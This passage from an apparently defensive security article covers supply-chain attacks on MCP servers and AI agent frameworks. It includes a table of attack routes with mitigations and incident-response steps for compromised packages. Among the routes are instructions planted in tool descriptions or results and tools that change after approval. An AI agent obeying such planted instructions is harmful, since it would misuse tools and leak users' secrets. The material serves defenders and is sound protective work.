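MCP's own guidance requires few of these measures. It only recommends sandboxing, but it does require the user's approval before a one-click installation. According to the MCP proposal for this rule, approval is needed partly because users get used to running anything labelled as an MCP server. The rule doesn't apply when a developer pastes an entry into a configuration file by hand.

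OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a broader list, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2026). It covers risks such as unexpected code execution and the abuse of identities and privileges. Shen and colleagues consider the list too general for MCP, because a tool that changes after approval falls under several of its categories. They are promoting their own, more detailed list of 38 threats, but the criticism is fair. A team can use OWASP's list to check that it has considered the main risks, but it needs MCP's guidance to configure a client.

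Companies can also use CISA's list of exploited flaws to decide which fixes should skip their waiting period.

### Measures for each way in

| Way in | Most useful measures | What can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation packages | Internal mirror, approved list of servers | A package that a reviewer approves by mistake |
| Hijacked releases of genuine packages | Waiting period, lock file, sandbox, outbound limits | Code that nobody detects during the wait |
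| Launch commands from web forms | Complete entries written by the developer, restricted access to connection tests | Anyone with a stolen administrator's key |
| Planted configuration files and project hooks | Approved list of servers, review of configuration changes on all branches | Changes that look like a coding agent's routine work |
| Servers that change after installation | Exact versions with a lock file, hash of the whole tool definition | New behaviour behind the web address of a remote server |
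| Instructions in tool descriptions or results | Approval for risky calls, outbound limits, a resistant model | Misuse of tools and destinations that the task needs |
| Saved LangChain objects and shared prompts | Updates, a short list of allowed classes, few secrets in the agent's environment | Forged messages, if the list allows them |
| LangGraph checkpoints and caches | Updates, strict mode, separate database logins | A rewritten conversation in a valid format |

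Sandboxes and narrow credentials also reduce the damage from most of the other attacks in the table. They are a good place to start because they don't depend on someone recognising the malicious component in time.

### Responding to a compromise

The attacker keeps every secret a compromised package has sent out, even after the package is uninstalled. The attacker may also still have a way back in, such as the SSH key that attackers added to a LiteLLM gateway or SANDWORM_MODE's rogue MCP server. Thoughtworks notes that, for the same reason, uninstalling the malicious Claude Code extension was not enough.

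Updating a compromised package to the newest version can install another malicious release that is harder to detect. After PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1 of Microsoft Agent Framework, the attacker uploaded 1.26.2 with a better-hidden startup hook. StepSecurity told users to go back to 1.26.0, the last clean release.

The order of the response also matters, because `langchain-core-mcp` seems to threaten to wipe the user's data if a GitHub token stops working. The following sequence combines StepSecurity's and Thoughtworks' advice with lessons from the earlier incidents:

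1. Disconnect the affected machines and build systems from the network. Don't run Python or `pip` on them, since either can trigger a startup hook.
2. Save logs and a copy of the disk, then list every secret that the code could have reached, including those of other programs on the machine.
3. From a clean machine, revoke and replace those secrets, end active sessions and cancel any temporary cloud access that is still valid. Check which cloud roles the affected machines could use, because replacing a password doesn't cancel a token issued to a machine.
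4. Rebuild the machines from a clean base with the last known good version. Don't copy back old configuration files, Git templates or startup files without inspecting them.
5. Search repositories, including all their branches, for new hooks and workflows. Check package registries for releases that nobody on the team made, and cloud services for new keys and accounts.
6. Review what the stolen identities did between the installation and their revocation, and warn customers or users if the attacker reached their data or published anything under the company's name.
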